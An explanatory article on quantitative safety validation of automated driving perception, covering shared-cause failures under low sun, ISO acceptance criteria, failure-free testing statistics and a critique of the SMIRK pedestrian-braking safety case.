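A hypothetical fleet of level 2 cars drives 100 million kilometres a year, 2% of it towards a low sun. On those stretches, a stopped vehicle or a pedestrian is in a car's path once every 100 kilometres, and perception misses 5% of these obstacles or detects them too late. Degradation detection may still register the glare and slow the car in time. If it doesn't, the driver may brake. All the numbers are illustrative.

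| Step | Rate if failures are independent | Number a year | Rate if glare causes all of them | Number a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles in the path in low sun | 1 per 100 km | 20,000 | 1 per 100 km | 20,000 |
| Perception misses the obstacle | 5% | 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Degradation detection misses the glare | 10% | 100 | 50% | 500 |
| The driver does not brake in time | 10% | 10 | 30% | 150 |

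If the failures are independent, 1% of missed obstacles end in a crash, but this rises to 15% if they share glare as a cause. The higher figure is more realistic for a car that uses the same cameras to find obstacles and to judge visibility, as in the nine Tesla crashes under investigation, because the sun is also in the driver's eyes.

Multiplying two average failure rates can give the wrong answer even when both were measured correctly. Suppose glare is mild for 80% of the missed obstacles and severe for the other 20%. Detection and the driver each fail 2.5% of the time in mild glare and 40% of the time in severe glare, and their failures are independent at each glare level. Both average failure rates are then 10%, and multiplying them predicts that detection and the driver fail together in 1% of cases, but the actual figure is 3.25%. The tree should use the rate at which each measure fails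 when the previous ones have already failed.

The tree also assumes that the car slows down automatically when it detects the glare. If the car only alerts the driver, the driver has to act whether or not the glare is detected. A driver who fails to act 5% of the time after an alert and 10% of the time without one would fail to respond to 5.5% of the missed obstacles (90% × 5% + 10% × 10%), even if glare affected neither detection nor the driver. A check that only warns the driver therefore removes much less risk than one that slows the car.

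### Finding and reducing shared causes

To find shared causes of failure, engineers can list everything each measure depends on, such as light, sensors, training data and computers, and look for items that appear on more than one list. They can then recreate each shared cause in tests and record whether the measures fail in the same runs.

| Shared cause | What can fail together | How to test for it | What reduces it |
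|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Obstacle detection, the visibility check and the driver | Drive towards the sun on a track and record all three | Radar, a check based on the sun's position, lower speed |
| The same training images | The main network and its backup | Run both on the same scenes and count joint misses | Separate training data, or a backup without machine learning |
| Frozen or delayed data | Every function that uses the combined sensor data | Delay the data deliberately | Timestamp checks before fusion |
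| A sensor out of alignment | Fusion, although each sensor seems healthy | Shift the calibration in recorded data | Continuous monitoring of the calibration |

According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, the assumption that sensors fail independently holds reasonably well when the sun blinds a camera and a radar keeps measuring distance. The assumption can be wrong when data is delayed or a sensor is misaligned. Fusion software cannot correct a misaligned sensor by giving it less weight, because the error affects every position the sensor reports.

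Adding sensors does not automatically give a car independent perception channels. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) contrasts a car that needs all its sensors together to model the road with one that has two separate channels and can keep driving safely on either one if the other fails.

ISO refers to the beta factor from IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, for the dependence that remains. The beta factor is the share of failures that affect both channels at once. If each channel fails once in 1,000 uses and 5% of those failures are shared, both fail together about 51 times in a million uses. Independent channels would do so once in a million, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared 5%.

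The next table applies three measures to the 150 crashes in the low-sun example.

| Measure | Changed rate | Crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 150 |
| Radar that finds most obstacles the camera misses | Perception misses 1% instead of 5% | 30 |
| Visibility check that also uses the sun's position | Detection fails 20% of the time instead of 50% | 60 |
| Stricter driver monitoring | The driver fails 20% of the time instead of 30% | 100 |
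| All three | All of the above | 8 |

The last row holds only if the measures do not weaken one another. Drivers who see the car handle glare every evening may stop paying attention. If they then failed 60% of the time, the total would triple to 24 crashes.

### Deciding what is acceptable

ISO lets developers decide how many crashes are acceptable, but they have to justify their criterion. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes two conditions in the current standard. The residual risk must be below the acceptance criterion, which can be a maximum probability of harm per hour, and there must be no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. The second condition protects people who face a high, predictable risk even when the average risk is low. ISO's 2019 text gives the example of a particular structure that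 always makes an emergency brake act too strongly. Even if few cars in a fleet ever pass the structure, someone who commutes past it faces the danger every day.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list the principles that ISO offers for setting the criterion:

| Principle | What the developers must show |
|---|---|
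| Globally at least as good | The total risk is no higher than that of comparable existing systems |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Reducing the risk further would take a disproportionate sacrifice |
| Positive risk balance | The system prevents more harm than it causes |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | The system adds little to the natural death rate of the healthiest age group |

The principles can lead to different conclusions. A car that is worse than a human driver in low sun but better in all other conditions could have a positive risk balance. Its risk might still not be as low as reasonably practicable if a cheap visibility check could reduce it further.

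The criterion limits harm, whereas tests mostly count wrong behaviour. ISO connects the two by dividing the acceptable rate of harm by the probabilities of the steps in between:

acceptable rate of false braking = acceptable rate of injury / (P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(injury))

Suppose one injury per 10 million kilometres is acceptable. If another car is following closely in 20% of false brakings, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and half the collisions injure someone, then 1% of false brakings cause an injury. The car may therefore brake falsely once per 100,000 kilometres. Testing for this rate takes a hundredth of the distance needed to test for the injury rate directly, but if the true chance of a collision is twice as high as assumed, the test would accept a car that causes injuries at twice the acceptable rate. Betschinske and colleagues note that the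 calculation leaves out the uncertainty in each probability.

Patel and colleagues explain that developers also sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A team can test a known hazard such as low sun directly, but it has to find unknown hazards first.

Simulation can repeat a scene with a pedestrian in front of a low sun thousands of times, but only with the glare that developers have modelled. A test track has real glare, but only for a short time each morning and evening. Driving on public roads exposes the system to unexpected conditions, but rarely to the specific one a team wants to test. ISO's example road-test plan assigns 50% of the data to day, 35% to night and 15% to dusk, with no separate share for low sun. Elsewhere, ISO recommends collecting camera data at dusk and dawn, and while overtaking lines of lorries whose long shadows cover the lane.

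After the tests, the team accepts the function for release, accepts it conditionally or rejects it. Monitoring after sale can then show whether the estimate of the remaining risk made at release was right.

### The limit of failure-free testing

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. After n trials without a failure, a team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000.

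The trials must be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred consecutive images of one pedestrian are closer to one trial than to 300.

To show that fewer than 1% of missed obstacles in low sun end in a crash, the team in the example needs to observe about 300 such misses without a crash. The fleet has one such miss every 100,000 kilometres, so this would take about 30 million kilometres of ordinary driving.

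For deaths, the distances are far longer. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses German statistics for 2019 to estimate that the average human driver causes one fatality in at least 250 million kilometres. A team would need 750 million kilometres without a fatality to show that a car is no worse than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would take 17 years to cover that distance, and a major software update could make the earlier kilometres irrelevant.

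Driving the target distance once without a failure gives only 63% confidence. A team also cannot make up for a failed test by driving further until the average meets the target, because this would let more unsafe systems pass. The team can plan from the start to allow one failure, but it then needs about 4.7/p trials instead of 3/p.

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to shorten road tests, including simulation, redundancy and routes chosen to provoke failures. All had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road driving. They also quote a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that a level 3 system needs about as much road testing as current level 2 systems. The usual calculation would require an infeasible distance for level 3, so the suggestion seems to be based more on practicality than on statistics.

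### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. When the radar detects an object less than 4 seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the detected object resembles the training data. The car brakes fully if it does and simple rules find nothing physically implausible.

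The team chose a very small operational design domain: rural single-lane roads with clear markings, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. The weather is clear, the sensors are clean and the sun is overhead, so the safety case does not cover low sun.

The check for unfamiliar objects is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. As in the lidar smoke test described earlier, a large error in the rebuilt image suggests an unfamiliar object, and SMIRK then does not brake. The aim is to avoid braking for objects such as boxes and cones. Engineers who had not trained the detector tested it on 208,884 images of people and shapes absent from its training data.

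| Result | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The check brought false detections below the limit but made misses 18 times as common. More seriously, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of the only man in the test set, a construction worker. All the additional misses were within 50 metres. If about a third of the close images showed the worker, SMIRK would have missed him in roughly 8% of them, which is over the limit even though the average miss rate was within it. Borg and colleagues published a separate comparison with the limits for children, but not for the worker.

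The design makes such errors worse. Unfamiliar clothing on a person is a reason for caution, but SMIRK responds to it by not braking. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object, so one bad image can prevent braking for the whole encounter.

In simulated drives, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with a simple shape. It also passed when the team repeated the scenarios with every number varied randomly by up to 10%. The team selected the scenarios to cover combinations of speed, distance and direction, so they were not a random sample of the ODD. Even if they had been, 25 successes would not rule out a failure rate of about 12%, by the 3/n rule.

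The simulated scenery hardly varies apart from moving clouds, and it contains only objects that the team added. The low false-detection rate is weak evidence about real roads, where signs, bins and animals are common. Every simulated pedestrian also returned the same radar signal.

An early version of the autoencoder processed the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But it could not distinguish the simple shapes from pedestrians, so the team limited it to the area around the object. This change removed a possible way for SMIRK to detect that it had left its ODD.

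Borg and colleagues adapted the 7% and 0.1% limits from earlier research rather than deriving them from an acceptable crash rate, so meeting the limits does not show that the residual risk is acceptable.

### The dispute over numerical safety arguments

Critics doubt that anyone can make that connection convincingly for machine learning. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that directly proving better-than-human perception would take 1.5 trillion labelled images in their most favourable case. Labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Some of the inputs are their own assumptions, including that automated cars must be at least ten times safer than human drivers. Without that factor, the cost would still be about €116 billion.

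Testing redundant systems separately could reduce the amount of driving needed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calculates that a direct test would take more than a billion hours of driving, and proposes relying on approximately independent sensor errors instead. Two fully independent systems could meet a target of one joint failure in a billion hours even if each failed once in about 32,000 hours. Confirming that rate would take about 95,000 failure-free hours of testing for each system.

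The paper concedes that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. It argues that the two sensors' errors are still likely to be approximately independent because the analysis treats missed objects and false detections separately. This argument is unconvincing for dense fog, where both sensors can miss the same distant pedestrian.

Gottschalk and colleagues give a formula for the joint failure rate of two systems that each fail with a small probability p and whose failures have a correlation of ρ:

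joint failure rate ≈ ρp + p²

If two systems each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, both fail together about 600 times in a million. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.58 to 0.74 between pairs of networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Training the networks on separate data reduced the correlation the most, while using a different network design made almost no difference. Training the networks to make different mistakes could remove the correlation, but it also made each network less accurate.

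These were small networks with high error rates, so the values may not apply to a camera and a radar on a real car. More generally, proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. A team can reduce the amount of data needed with physical evidence, for example that sunlight does not affect radar, but it also has to rule out shared software and training data.

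Another approach is to split a rare failure into parts that are easier to measure. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method, included in the current ISO standard, that multiplies how often a trigger occurs by the probability of failure when it does. If a team establishes each part with 97.5% confidence, it can have at least 95% confidence in the product. For low sun, the team could measure exposure from ordinary driving logs and the miss rate in dedicated tests. This saves a great deal of driving, but only if the glare in the tests is as severe as on the road.

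The team also has to define what counts as a failure. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* raises the question of whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed. One missed frame rarely matters, but 30 in a row can delay braking by a second. *The missing link* (2021) therefore sets a limit on the rate of dangerous sequences of errors in each condition and calculates that rate from patterns of errors in single frames. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) also accounts for the traffic situation, because many perception errors never lead to a collision.

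*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* goes furthest in defending numerical arguments. It simulates the risk in each hazardous scenario and adds up the results to predict how often the system will cause injuries of different severity. It acknowledges that the risk from some hazards can only be estimated roughly. The total also leaves out any scenario nobody has thought of.

Such a total cannot prove that a car will cause fewer deaths than human drivers, as the critics say, but less precise numbers can still help developers choose between measures. In the low-sun example, radar prevents more crashes than stricter driver monitoring however often the fleet drives towards the sun, because that changes both results in the same proportion. To claim that only eight crashes a year would remain, the developers would have to measure how often perception, degradation detection and drivers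 fail together in real glare.
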